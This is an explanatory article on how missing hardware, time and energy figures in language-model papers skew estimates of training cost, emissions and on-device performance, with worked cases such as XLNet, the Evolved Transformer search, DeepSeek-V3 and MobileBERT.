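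A comparison has to use the score of the model that the user will run. ALBERT's 89.4 percent on RACE came from an ensemble, while its best single model scored 86.5 percent. Lan and colleagues built their ensembles from 6 to 17 trained versions, depending on the task. A user would have to accept the lower score or pay to run several models for every question.

The objection fails for people who plan to train a model, for example on medical records or in a language that existing models handle badly. They need to know which method works best within their budget, and they can't learn that from the leaderboard. Clark and colleagues' results for small models include the hardware and training times needed for this comparison. On a single V100 GPU, ELECTRA-Small scored 76.0 on GLUE after 12 hours, while a BERT model of the same size scored 75.1 after four days.

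Missing figures can make it hard to choose between models with similar accuracy. On a test of sorting film reviews into positive and negative, ULMFiT reached 95.40 percent accuracy. BERT-Large, with ten times the parameters and 72 times the training text, was only 0.09 percentage points better. A team that mainly needs to classify reviews might prefer ULMFiT because it would take less compute to train. But Howard and Ruder reported no chips, hours or FLOP, so the team can't learn from their paper how much less.

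## What do missing figures do to estimates of money and energy?

A mistake in the number of chips, the hours, the price or the power draw leads directly to a mistake in the estimate of money or energy. Some estimates published in 2019 were wrong by factors of 4 to 88. Some of these errors occurred because developers had left out figures, and others because readers misunderstood published figures.

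### Three prices for XLNet

Soon after XLNet came out in June 2019, Elliot Turner, an AI entrepreneur, wrote on Twitter that it cost $245,000 to train. He worked from a sentence in the first version of the paper, which gave the hardware as 512 TPU v3 chips and the time as about 2.5 days, or 60 hours. Synced's *The Staggering Cost of Training SOTA AI Models* pointed out that Google's price of $8 an hour was for a whole v3 device, which holds four chips or eight cores. The result therefore depends on what "512" counts:

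| If 512 means | Number of devices | Cost of 60 hours at $8 per device-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 512 | $245,760 |
| Chips | 128 | $61,440 |
| Cores | 64 | $30,720 |

James Bradbury, a Google researcher, also arrived at $61,440, but added that Yang and colleagues might have meant cores rather than chips. They wrote "chips" and kept the word when they revised the paper, so $61,440 is the best estimate. The paper gave the type of chip, the number of chips and the training time, and Turner's mistake was about Google's price list rather than a missing figure.

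Synced quoted the original sentence in full, which confirms that the 2.5 days belonged to the first training run. The later run of 5.5 days would have cost more than twice as much:

128 devices × $8 × 132 hours = $135,168

Google also offered a cheaper "pre-emptible" rate for machines that it could take back at short notice. Strubell and colleagues list this rate as $2.40 an hour for v3, at which the same run would cost about $40,600. Google paid neither price, since it owned the chips.

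The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI avoided this confusion with Grover, a model for writing and detecting fake news. They reported a price of $0.30 per v3 core-hour, two weeks of training and a total cost of $25,000. A reader can calculate from these figures that they used roughly 250 cores, presumably 256, or 32 devices.

The same confusion made Strubell and colleagues' upper estimate of the cost of training BERT-Base, $6,912, four times too high. Synced's estimate of the same amount for BERT-Large was correct because that model did train on 16 devices.

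The price of training GPT-2 is less clear. Strubell and colleagues calculated $43,008 by multiplying 32 chips by 168 hours and $8, but $8 was the hourly list price of a device with four chips. If OpenAI used 32 chips, the list price was $10,752. If it used 32 devices, as the press report of 256 cores implies, $43,008 is correct.

### How Strubell and colleagues estimated energy

Strubell and colleagues wanted to show researchers how much money and carbon their models cost. They took the hardware and training time from published sources, measured power draw on their own machines and combined them in one formula:

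energy (kWh) = 1.58 × t × (p<sub>c</sub> + p<sub>r</sub> + g × p<sub>g</sub>) ÷ 1,000

Here t is the training time in hours, g is the number of GPUs, and p<sub>c</sub>, p<sub>r</sub> and p<sub>g</sub> are the power draws, in watts, of the CPUs, the memory and one GPU. The factor 1.58 is the global average power usage effectiveness (PUE) for 2018. PUE is the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to the energy that reaches its computers.

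They then multiplied the energy by 0.954, the average number of pounds of CO<sub>2</sub> equivalent emitted per kilowatt-hour of American electricity. CO<sub>2</sub> equivalent (CO<sub>2</sub>e) also counts other greenhouse gases, such as methane, converted into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

For BERT, 64 V100 GPUs drew about 12,042 watts with their processors and memory, and trained for 79.2 hours:

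1.58 × 79.2 × 12,042 ÷ 1,000 = 1,507 kWh, and 1,507 × 0.954 = 1,438 lb of CO<sub>2</sub>e

Their main results were:

| Model | Hardware | Hours | Energy (kWh) | CO<sub>2</sub>e (lb) | Cloud cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, big version | 8 P100 GPUs | 84 | 201 | 192 | $289–$981 |
| ELMo | 3 P100 GPUs | 336 | 275 | 262 | $433–$1,472 |
| BERT-Base | 64 V100 GPUs | 79 | 1,507 | 1,438 | $3,751–$12,571 |
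| Architecture search | 8 P100 GPUs | 274,120 | 656,347 | 626,155 | $942,973–$3,201,722 |

For comparison, "Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" estimates emissions of 1,984 lb of CO2 equivalent for one passenger's flight between New York and San Francisco, and 126,000 lb for an average car over its lifetime, including fuel. Each cost range runs from the pre-emptible price to the normal price.

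The BERT row is based on the time that Nvidia reported for training a BERT model on its own GPUs, not on the run that produced Google's model, because Strubell and colleagues had no power figures for TPUs. Google researchers later measured an average of 221 watts for a v2 chip and 283 for a v3 chip, including each chip's share of the server's power. With Google's typical PUE of 1.10, BERT-Base's 16 chips would have used about 370 kWh in four days if they were v2, or 480 if they were v3. Either figure is less than a third of the one in the table. The missing TPU generation affects the energy estimate less than the compute estimate, which it changes by a factor of 2.3.

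### The search for the Evolved Transformer

The last row of the table, which became the most famous, refers to an automated search for a better model design. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes the search. The program generated designs, trained each one on translation from English to German, altered the best and repeated. It went through 15,000 designs and 979 million training steps, dropping most designs early to save compute. The winner, the Evolved Transformer, translates as well as the original Transformer with fewer parameters.

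Strubell and colleagues estimated the search's energy from the time it took to train the big version of the original Transformer, 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight P100 GPUs:

979,000,000 × 84 ÷ 300,000 = 274,120 hours on eight GPUs

This led to 626,155 lb of CO<sub>2</sub>e, or 284 metric tons, about as much as five cars emit in their lifetimes.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) recalculated the figure in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* and got 3.2 tons, which is 88 times lower. Their team at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, included all three researchers who had run the search. The table shows how the estimate shrinks.

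| Correction | Estimate divided by | CO<sub>2</sub>e remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | – | 284 tons |
| The search trained the base version of the model, not the big one | 2.3 | 122 tons |
| Each design trained on one chip with an eighth of the text per step | 8 | 15.2 tons |
| The chips were TPU v2, which do more work per watt than P100s | 3.3 | 4.6 tons |
| Google's data centre had a PUE of 1.10, not 1.58 | 1.4 | 3.2 tons |

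The first two corrections multiply to 18.7 and concern the amount of work, because So and colleagues had searched with a small "proxy" task and scaled up the best designs afterwards. The other two multiply to about 5 and concern the machines. Local electricity was about as carbon-intensive as the American average, so it barely changed the result.

Patterson and colleagues had an interest in a low number, since the search was Google's, but anyone can check the factor of 18.7 against published details. Outsiders cannot repeat Google's measurements of the TPUs' power draw, 208 watts per chip, for that run. Google also measured a P100 training the big Transformer at 296 watts, including its share of the server's power. Strubell and colleagues had used 189 watts, so the higher figure would have raised their original estimate.

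### What the search paper had reported

So and colleagues had published quite a lot in their preprint of February 2019. They gave the number of designs, the total number of steps and the type of chip, and wrote that each worker used one TPU v2 chip. They also gave the time to train the base model for 300,000 steps on such a chip, 10 hours, and added that this was the set-up in their search. That is enough to work out the chip time:

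979,000,000 ÷ 300,000 × 10 hours = about 32,630 chip-hours

So and colleagues did not report the elapsed time of the search, its energy use or the data centre. The size of each training step was also hard to work out, because the preprint gave a batch of about 870,000 tokens without stating how many chips shared it. The conference version replaced this with 4,096 tokens per chip, and the factor of 8 comes from that detail.

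Strubell and colleagues also calculated chip-hours for the search. Their table lists 32,623 TPU hours, at a cost of $44,055 to $146,848, directly below a GPU row that works out to 2.2 million GPU-hours. If both rows were right, one TPU v2 chip would be as fast as 67 P100s, but Patterson and colleagues measured a ratio of 4 to 5. The mismatch was a sign that the GPU row was wrong, though Strubell and colleagues had no measured ratio to compare it with.

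The missing figures therefore explain only part of the error. Nobody outside Google could have known the power draw or the data centre, which account for the factor of 5. The factor of 2.3 for the smaller model was avoidable, because the preprint stated the model size. The factor of 8 was partly avoidable. Patterson and colleagues accept some of the blame, since the necessary details were "scattered in several subsections" of the search paper. One sentence giving the total chip-hours would probably have prevented most of the error.

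The TPU row also has the device-price problem. If each chip is priced at a quarter of the device price, the search would have cost about $11,000 to $37,000. In their text, Strubell and colleagues wrote that the search cost at least $150,000 and improved translation by 0.1 points on BLEU, the standard score.

The corrected 3.2 tons covers only the main search. Before that search, So and colleagues tested their method by running it three times and running four alternatives three times each. By their step counts, twelve of these fifteen searches took about 5.3 billion steps in total. They gave no count for the other three, which started from random designs. If those three were as long on average as the searches with the proposed method, the total is about 6.5 billion steps, more than six times as many as in the main search. If each step used as much energy as in the main search, the fifteen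 searches add around 21 tons. Neither Strubell and colleagues nor Patterson and colleagues counted them.

### How the search became "training one model"

The figure grew further as others cited it. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 1,000 papers had cited Strubell and colleagues on the emissions of machine learning. Some of these papers mistook the search that produced the Evolved Transformer for the training of the model. They reported that training one model took over two million GPU-hours, cost millions of dollars and emitted as much carbon as five cars. An *IEEE Spectrum* article extrapolated from Strubell and colleagues' 2019 study to a future model that would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month.

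Strubell and colleagues made this misreading easy by listing the search in their opening table under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", although they did mention architecture search in the row itself.

In a Google blog post, *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (2022), lead researcher Patterson wrote that training the Evolved Transformer actually took 120 TPU hours, cost $40 and emitted 2.4 kg of CO<sub>2</sub>e, 120,000 times less than 284 tons.

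The comparison overstates the gap, because the 2.4 kg assumes a data centre in Iowa and subtracts the clean electricity that Google buys there. Without the subtraction, the team's 2021 paper gives 14.3 kg, a gap of about 20,000 times. The claim that the search emitted around 1,300 times as much as one training run has the same problem, because the search ran in Georgia and its emissions figure includes no such subtraction. The search used 250 times as much energy as a training run (7,500 kWh against 30 kWh).

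A search can also reduce emissions overall. Patterson and colleagues calculated that using the Evolved Transformer for Meena, a Google chatbot, saved 48.5 tons of emissions in a single training run, 15 times as much as the search for that architecture had emitted.

### Estimates with the developer's help

GPT-3 shows what an outsider can do when the developer fills the gaps. OpenAI had published a total of 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for the model. It then privately told Patterson and colleagues that each V100 GPU ran at 24.6 teraFLOP/s and drew 330 watts, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.10:

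3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> ÷ (24.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ÷ 3,600 = 3.55 million GPU-hours

3.55 million × 0.33 kW × 1.10 = 1,287,000 kWh

The number of GPUs does not appear in the calculation, because 1,000 GPUs running for 20 weeks use as much energy as 10,000 running for two. But the estimate does depend on the speed of each chip. The chips ran at 24.6 teraFLOP/s, about a fifth of their peak, so assuming a third would have made the energy estimate about 40 percent too low.

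The carbon figure, 552 tons, is less certain. Patterson and colleagues used the American average for emissions per kilowatt-hour, since they did not have the figure for Microsoft's data centre. They found that this rate can vary five- to tenfold within one country and even one company.

They also checked two online calculators against their own results. The one by Lacoste and colleagues gave results 0.53 to 1.64 times the team's, and Green Algorithms gave results 0.91 to 2.42 times the team's. So an outsider who knows the chips, hours and region can usually get within a factor of about two. The 88-fold error arose because the inputs described the wrong work and hardware.

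### Development compute

Most published estimates cover only the final run. Epoch AI warns in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* that its cost estimates include the compute of the final runs and "nothing more".

Estimates can miss a lot of computing when papers leave out training figures. Strubell and colleagues logged 4,789 training jobs for LISA, their 2018 grammar-analysis model. The jobs came from 123 small searches for good settings and took 9,998 GPU-days in total, or 27 years on a single GPU. That is equivalent to about 60 GPUs running constantly for six months.

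| Work | GPU-hours | Cloud cost | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model once | 120 | $52–$175 | $5 |
| Tuning it for a new dataset (24 jobs) | 2,880 | $1,238–$4,205 | $118 |
| The whole project (4,789 jobs) | 239,942 | $103,000–$350,000 | $9,870 |

The whole project took 2,000 times as much compute as training the model once. Such a ratio is possible only for small models, since nobody could afford to train a very large one thousands of times. Patterson and colleagues thought developers of large models probably experiment on smaller tasks, and cited one project whose exploration took about as many resources as its final training.

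Better measurements have come from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models' code and data. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) measured the institute's OLMo models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. The development runs emitted 159 tons of CO<sub>2</sub>e and the final runs emitted 312. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) did the same for Olmo 3, with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Of 8.34 million GPU-hours, 6.85 million, or 82.2 percent, went to development.

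The 2026 paper puts the earlier development share at about 50 percent of the total, but the 2025 paper's 50 percent measures development relative to the final runs. Development accounted for about a third of total emissions and 41 percent of total GPU-hours, so the share doubled.

Olmo 3's development share was 68.5 percent in pretraining and above 91 percent in every later stage. Each stage needs its own experiments with data and settings, and its final run is often small. At 32 billion parameters, the final steps specific to the model that reasons at length before answering used 17 times as much energy as those for the model that answers directly. Most of that energy was used to generate practice answers.

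| Project | Final run or runs | Whole project | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 120 GPU-hours | 239,942 GPU-hours | 2,000 |
| OLMo models, 2025 study | About 0.97 million | 1.65 million | 1.7 |
| Olmo 3 | 1.49 million | 8.34 million | 5.6 |
| Three AI companies, by spending | 10 to 23 percent | 100 percent | 4 to 10 |

The last row is an estimate from financial disclosures that Morrison and colleagues cite, and it compares final runs with all of the companies' spending on research compute. The ratio ranges from 1.7 to 2,000, which is too wide for a general rule. For large models built since 2025, multiplying the final run by 4 to 10 is a reasonable guess, but it rests on one open project and one outside estimate.

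Olmo 3's GPU-hours also exclude 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip, which the institute used to generate training text. The project emitted about 4,251 tons, counting these hours and the manufacture of the hardware. The final runs account for 647 tons, or 15 percent.

### DeepSeek-V3

In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek estimated a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 GPUs at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

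DeepSeek wrote that this cost figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments on the design, methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries and uses an assumed rental price, so it is not the amount DeepSeek paid.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and the cost figure for V3 became news. Many commentators treated it as the cost of R1, or of everything DeepSeek had done, and compared it with the entire budgets of American companies. On 27 January Nvidia's share price fell by 17 percent as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

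DeepSeek had disclosed more than most of its competitors. It published the chip, the hours and the price, so readers could substitute their own price. If final runs were 10 to 23 percent of its research compute, as in the three companies above, the total would be $24 million to $56 million, which is still cheap. The $5.6 million covers only the final run, so it should be compared with the cost of another company's final run, which most competitors did not publish.

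### Planning a run at a university

Academic groups need these figures most when deciding whether they can afford a project. If they budget only for the final run, they can run out of money during tuning. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) gives list-price ranges of $2,500 to $50,000 for a model with 110 million parameters, $10,000 to $200,000 for 340 million and $80,000 to $1.6 million for 1.5 billion. The top of each range is 20 times the bottom because it covers a project with tuning and repeated runs rather than a single run.

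The same paper estimates the cost of a single training run of T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, at well above $1.3 million. Patterson and colleagues later reported that the run used 512 TPU v3 chips for 20 days. At $8 per hour for each four-chip device, that comes to $491,520, so the estimate was apparently more than 2.6 times too high. A university that relied on it might have given up on a similar project too early.

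Overestimates can also mislead academics about what their own hardware can do. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed academic researchers about their GPUs and measured how long it would take to pretrain existing models on them. The original developers had trained Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on 64 GPUs for three days. The team found that four GPUs could do it in 18 days, fewer than half the GPU-days. They could make this comparison because the developers had published the hardware, the time and the training recipe.

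According to Synced, Google also suggested that researchers on tight budgets could pretrain BERT-Base on one pre-emptible v2 TPU device in about two weeks for about $500. That is about 14 device-days, close to the 16 that Devlin and colleagues reported for the original run, so they may have used v2 devices too. Their paper doesn't give the version.

Buying hardware can be cheaper than renting it for a long project. Strubell and colleagues calculated that buying the GPUs for LISA would have cost $145,000 plus electricity, about half the normal cloud price. A group can make that choice only if it knows roughly how many GPU-hours the whole project will take, which figures for the final training run do not show.

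### Public claims about AI's footprint

Bad estimates last longest when only the developer has the records to correct them. Patterson and colleagues needed Google's records to correct the original estimate, and they published their correction almost two years after it appeared. By then the comparison with five cars had spread widely. Luccioni and colleagues traced the claim that a ChatGPT request uses 3 watt-hours, which spread in much the same way.

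Better figures for individual models would not show how much energy AI uses overall. Patterson and colleagues measured Google's machine-learning energy use during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Each time, it was 10 to 15 percent of the company's total, and training accounted for about two-fifths of it. Google used 12.2 terawatt-hours in 2019, which suggests that training used roughly 500,000 to 700,000 megawatt-hours that year.

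The final runs of the four large Google models that the team examined in 2021 together used 521 megawatt-hours, about a thousandth of the energy Google used for training. The rest went to experiments, other models and repeated training for Google's products. Even a complete set of final-run figures for well-known models would therefore have left out nearly all of that energy.

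## Do missing figures make models harder to run on small devices?

Missing training figures mostly don't make models harder to run on small devices. A phone or laptop runs a finished model, and the memory, time and energy this takes depend on the model's design and the device, not on how much computation the developer used to train it.

In a sentence about missing resource figures, Aßenmacher and Heumann wrote that resource consumption should be accounted for because it may harm the environment and "also limits portability to smaller devices". They cited Strubell and colleagues for the environmental claim but gave no source or experiment for the one about devices. They may have been thinking of model size as well, since their table of resources lists parameters next to training hardware. Size does limit what a phone can run, but the table gives a parameter count for every model, although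 they had to infer ULMFiT's.

### What a device has to supply

Someone who wants to put a model on a phone needs to know five things:

- the memory for the parameters, which is their number multiplied by the bytes used to store each one;
- the working memory for intermediate results;
- the number of operations per output;
- the latency, or the time the user waits for an answer;
- the energy each answer takes from the battery.

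Training compute gives none of these. By the usual approximations, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token and running the model takes about 2, so:

training compute ≈ 3 × tokens in training × inference compute per token

A small model trained on a lot of text can therefore have the same total training compute as a large model trained on little. Clark and colleagues list training and inference compute side by side. The inference figures are for a passage of 128 tokens, about the length of a short email.

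| Model | Training FLOP | Inference FLOP | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-Small, trained for 6 hours | 8.9 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 3.7 billion | 74.1 |
| ELECTRA-Small, trained for 4 days | 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 3.7 billion | 79.9 |
| ELMo | 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 26 billion | 71.2 |
| GPT | 4.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 30 billion | 78.8 |
| BERT-Base | 6.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 29 billion | 82.2 |

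The longer ELECTRA-Small run used 16 times as much training compute as the shorter one, but both models need the same amount of compute to run. ELMo took far less training compute than BERT-Base but needs almost as many operations per passage.

The ELECTRA-Small rows suggest the opposite of what Aßenmacher and Heumann wrote. The extra training raised the score by 5.8 points without making the model heavier, so a developer who wants a good model for phones has a reason to use more compute for training.

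### ALBERT-Base is small but not fast

Parameter counts are a better guide than training compute to how hard a model is to run on a small device, and papers did report them. They work well for ordinary transformers. In *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021) found a correlation of 0.994 between parameters and inference FLOP among transformers that classify images. But parameter counts can be badly misleading, as they are for the smallest ALBERT.

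ALBERT-Base has 12 million parameters, which Lan and colleagues reported as an 89 percent reduction from BERT-Base. Most of the reduction comes from how the two models store their layers. BERT-Base stores twelve different layers, while ALBERT-Base stores one layer of about 7 million parameters and applies it twelve times, so a phone running it still has to do the arithmetic for twelve layers.

Iandola, Shaw and colleagues (2020), in *SqueezeBERT*, timed both models on a Pixel 3, a Google phone from 2018. The table combines their timings with the memory each model needs.

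| | BERT-Base | ALBERT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 110 million | 12 million |
| Memory for parameters, at 4 bytes each | 440 MB | 48 MB |
| Largest intermediate result in a layer | 1.6 MB | 1.6 MB |
| FLOP for 128 tokens | 22.5 billion | 22.5 billion |
| Time on a Pixel 3 | 1,690 ms | 1,690 ms |

The intermediate results are the same size because both models keep 768 values per token and widen them to 3,072 inside each layer. For 128 tokens, the widened results take about 1.6 MB (128 tokens × 3,072 values × 4 bytes). When a phone only runs a model, it can discard each layer's results as soon as later steps have used them, so working memory stays small for short passages.

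The operation count is also easy to check. A standard transformer layer has about 12 × width<sup>2</sup> parameters, so for either model:

12 layers × 12 × 768<sup>2</sup> × 2 FLOP × 128 tokens = 21.7 billion FLOP

Computing attention between the tokens adds about 0.6 billion FLOP, bringing the total close to 22.5 billion. Multiplying ALBERT-Base's 12 million stored parameters by 2 FLOP and 128 tokens would instead give 3.1 billion, about a seventh of the true figure.

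ALBERT-Base saves memory, and at 48 MB it is much easier to download than BERT-Base at 440 MB. Iandola and colleagues add that models with few parameters can also be more energy-efficient. But users wait as long for an answer from ALBERT-Base as from BERT-Base, and the answer is slightly worse. ALBERT-Base averaged 80.1 against 82.3 for BERT-Base in tests by Lan and colleagues.

During training, ALBERT-Base processed text about 19 percent faster than BERT-Base on the same number of TPUs. But part of that gain came from the TPUs exchanging less data, a speedup that a single phone wouldn't get.

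The largest ALBERT has fewer parameters than BERT-Large but needs about eight times as many operations per passage, the same ratio as in training. Lan and colleagues named faster inference as an important next step.

### Two ways of counting the same model

Clark and colleagues put BERT-Base at 29 billion FLOP, while Iandola and colleagues put it at 22.5 billion. Desislavov and colleagues copied BERT-Base's figure from the first paper and ALBERT-Base's from the second, so ALBERT-Base appears to need 22 percent fewer operations in their table, although both models need the same number when counted the same way.

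The difference very probably comes from the table that turns words into numbers. Iandola and colleagues count looking up a word as essentially zero FLOP. If Clark and colleagues counted it as a full matrix multiplication, it would add:

2 FLOP × 128 tokens × 30,000 words × 768 values = 5.9 billion FLOP

This is about nine-tenths of the gap. The same calculation explains about the same share of the gap for ELECTRA-Small, which the two papers put at 3.7 and 2.6 billion. On the Pixel 3, the lookup took 0.26 percent of BERT-Base's running time, so the lower count is the better one for phones.

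### Speed on real phones

Even a correct FLOP count doesn't determine how fast a model runs. Iandola and colleagues also timed several smaller models related to BERT on the Pixel 3, including their own SqueezeBERT. The last column shows the number of operations divided by the time.

| Model | Parameters | FLOP for 128 tokens | Time | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 109 million | 22.5 billion | 1,690 ms | 13 billion |
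| DistilBERT | 66 million | 11.3 billion | 814 ms | 14 billion |
| MobileBERT | 25.3 million | 5.4 billion | 572 ms | 9 billion |
| SqueezeBERT | 51.1 million | 7.4 billion | 390 ms | 19 billion |
| ELECTRA-Small | 14.0 million | 2.6 billion | 248 ms | 11 billion |
| TinyBERT | 14.5 million | 1.2 billion | 118 ms | 10 billion |

SqueezeBERT has twice as many parameters as MobileBERT and needs more operations, but it finishes in about two-thirds of the time. This may be partly because MobileBERT has 24 layers and SqueezeBERT has 12, and some steps in each layer take much longer than their number of operations would suggest. In BERT-Base, the step that relates tokens to each other accounts for 2.7 percent of the operations but 11.3 percent of the time.

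Sun, Yu and colleagues (2020) found the same thing in *MobileBERT*. They timed their model on a Pixel 4 phone and found that two minor steps in each layer, one that rescales the values and one that applies a curved function to them, took up much of the time. Replacing both with simpler versions cut the time from 192 to 62 milliseconds, while the compute count stayed at 5.7 billion FLOP. The faster model scored 77.7 on GLUE, 0.8 points lower than the slower one.

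A model's speed also depends on the software and hardware it runs on. Sun and colleagues measured 342 milliseconds for BERT-Base on the Pixel 4, about a fifth of the time that Iandola and colleagues measured on the Pixel 3. The teams used different software as well as different phones, so these figures don't show how much of the gap is due to the phone. MobileBERT was 5.5 times as fast as BERT-Base in the test by Sun and colleagues, who developed it, and 3.0 times as fast in the test by Iandola and colleagues.

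Independent tests on the same phone agree much better. MobileBERT's developers reported a latency of 620 milliseconds on a Pixel 3, and Iandola and colleagues later measured 572. A latency figure is therefore useful if it is reported with the phone, software and input length, but an app developer who supports many phones has to test the model on each important one.

### Pruning and quantization

Shrinking a model does not always make it faster. Xia and colleagues warned in their 2020 survey that sharing parameters does not always reduce computation, which makes it less useful than methods that also bring speed. They also noted that pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little, can remove 90 to 95 percent of a model's parameters without always making it faster, because the remaining ones are scattered and hard for chips to process in parallel.

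Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits without changing the parameter or FLOP counts. Sun and colleagues converted MobileBERT from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers and lost at most half a point on any of the five tests they list. This reduced the memory needed for its 25.3 million parameters from 101 MB to about 25 MB. That is about half the memory ALBERT-Base needs at 32 bits per parameter, although MobileBERT has twice as many parameters.

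Memory matters even more for larger models that write text. A model with 3 billion parameters takes up 12 GB at 4 bytes each and 1.5 GB at half a byte each, so the number format can determine whether it fits on a laptop. The format also affects speed. An ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token it writes, so if the laptop can read 50 GB from memory per second, the 12 GB version cannot write more than about 4 tokens per second, while the 1.5 GB version could reach about 33. Neither the memory limit nor the speed limit depends on how the model was trained.

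### The figures that were missing

For people with small devices, the more serious gap was in inference figures. Desislavov and colleagues collected inference FLOP for 19 language models published from 2017 to 2020. They credit only five of the counts to the models' own papers, all of which were about efficiency. Those five are for two sizes of ELECTRA, two of MobileBERT, and SqueezeBERT. Most of the other counts came from later papers by other teams. For BERT-Large, Desislavov and colleagues used ELECTRA-Large's figure because the two models have the same design.

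Energy figures were scarcer still. Desislavov and colleagues wrote that papers rarely report the energy one inference takes, so they estimated it:

energy in joules = FLOP for one inference ÷ FLOP the chip performs per joule

Based on Desislavov and colleagues' efficiency figures for two Nvidia server chips from 2018, BERT-Base would use about 0.16 joules per passage on a V100 and 0.06 on a T4, which is designed for inference. These estimates assume that the chip is fully used, and they work better for comparing models of the same design, because energy use follows FLOP less closely across designs. Desislavov and colleagues give no efficiency figures for phone chips, so their method can't show how much a model drains a phone's battery.

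Small models were also hard to compare. Xia and colleagues complained that almost no two compression papers used the same version of BERT and the same tests. They pointed to a 2020 competition on the energy used for inference as a start.

### Adapting a model on the device

Training figures do matter to someone who wants to train on the device. Pretraining on a phone is not feasible. At the speed Iandola and colleagues measured, a Pixel 3 would take about 150 years to perform the operations that Clark and colleagues counted for pretraining BERT-Base.

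Fine-tuning is more realistic, for instance to adapt a model to private messages that should not leave the phone. Including the backward pass, learning from a passage takes about three times as many operations as running the model on it. A Pixel 3 that runs BERT-Base in 1.69 seconds would therefore need about 5 seconds per passage. Going through a GLUE task with 2,500 examples once would take three and a half hours, and the largest task, with 393,000 examples, would take 23 days. Sun and colleagues tried going through the examples between 2 and 10 times when they fine-tuned MobileBERT.

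Fine-tuning also takes more memory. The usual optimizers keep three more numbers for each parameter, which brings the total at 4 bytes per number to about 1.8 GB for BERT-Base and about 190 MB for ALBERT-Base. The phone also has to keep every layer's results until the backward pass has used them, or recalculate them with an extra forward pass. Someone planning to fine-tune on a phone needs to know how much time and memory fine-tuning takes, and the developer's pretraining total would not provide either figure.

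### The teacher's compute

Many small models are made by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Clark and colleagues pointed out that pretraining the teacher first takes substantial compute. A reader who sees only the student's size or its own training run will underestimate the total compute used.

To build MobileBERT, for example, Sun and colleagues first designed a teacher with 293 million parameters and trained it for 500,000 steps on 256 TPU v3 chips. They then trained MobileBERT on the same schedule, plus 240,000 steps in which it learned to copy the teacher layer by layer. They reported the teacher's chips, steps and batch size, but no compute total. The usual approximations give a rough idea of how the work was divided. The table leaves out the 240,000 extra steps.

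| Work | FLOP per token |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 1.76 billion |
| Running the teacher while the student learns | 0.59 billion |
| Training the student | 0.15 billion |

Training the student, MobileBERT, took about 6 percent of the total compute. Even during distillation, running the teacher took almost four times as much compute as training the student.

The team also trained nine versions of the teacher and tested four versions of the student to choose the designs. Each trial teacher used an eighth as many passages as the final teacher, and together the nine took about 0.8 times as much compute, if the passages were equally long.

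Training with the teacher raised MobileBERT's MNLI score from 80.8 to 84.4, the same as BERT-Base's. It also put MobileBERT ahead of SqueezeBERT, which scored 82.3 without distillation and 82.5 with a simpler kind.

People who download MobileBERT don't have to repeat any of this training, since they can fine-tune the model without the teacher. One teacher can also train many students, so it would be unfair to attribute all of its training compute to each of them, although Sun and colleagues built this teacher specifically for MobileBERT. The total compute matters to a team that wants to build a similar model, perhaps for a language that MobileBERT doesn't cover. Such a team could see a model with 25 million parameters and plan for a sixteenth of the compute it would need. Missing training figures can therefore make it harder to create models for small devices, and only this part of Aßenmacher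 and Heumann's claim is correct.

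## Do developers report more now, and do checklists and laws help?

Research papers mention computing resources more often than they did in 2019. The companies with the most widely used models mostly do not publish the figures, and in a 2025 study only two of thirteen had published the compute used for their main model's final training run. Conferences now ask every author about compute. European law requires many developers to record the figures, but they only have to show them to regulators.

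### What researchers asked for

In 2019 Strubell and colleagues asked authors to report training time, a measure of training that doesn't depend on the hardware, and how sensitive a model is to its settings. Aßenmacher and Heumann followed with their list of eleven items. In 2023 researchers at Epoch AI asked all machine-learning authors to report the FLOP of the final training run. They also asked them to name the provider of their computers, because that would show who has access to enough hardware to train large models.

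Other researchers concentrated on the climate. Patterson and colleagues recommended that papers state emissions, so that developers compete on more than the quality of their models. Chiu, in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 edition of the machine-learning conference ICML, proposed that authors report five figures:

- the total energy in kilowatt-hours;
- the carbon emissions;
- the carbon intensity of the local electricity grid;
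- the data centre's PUE;
- the region where the computers stand.

*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) also calls for every paper to report emissions. It compares this with medical research, where scientists calculate in advance how few subjects a trial needs. It also proposes a measure, k, for comparing the carbon efficiency of methods that learn in repeated steps.

These proposals would serve different readers. Chiu's five figures include no chips, hours or FLOP. A reader who knew only that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours in a data centre with a PUE of 1.10 could not tell whether that energy powered 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on old chips or several times as many on newer ones. A reader also cannot convert a FLOP total into energy without knowing the chip. Emissions depend on location as well as energy use. Chiu calculates that 1,000 GPU-hours emit 6 kg of CO<sub>2</sub> in Quebec and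 195 kg in Australia, and therefore wants authors to give both energy and carbon.

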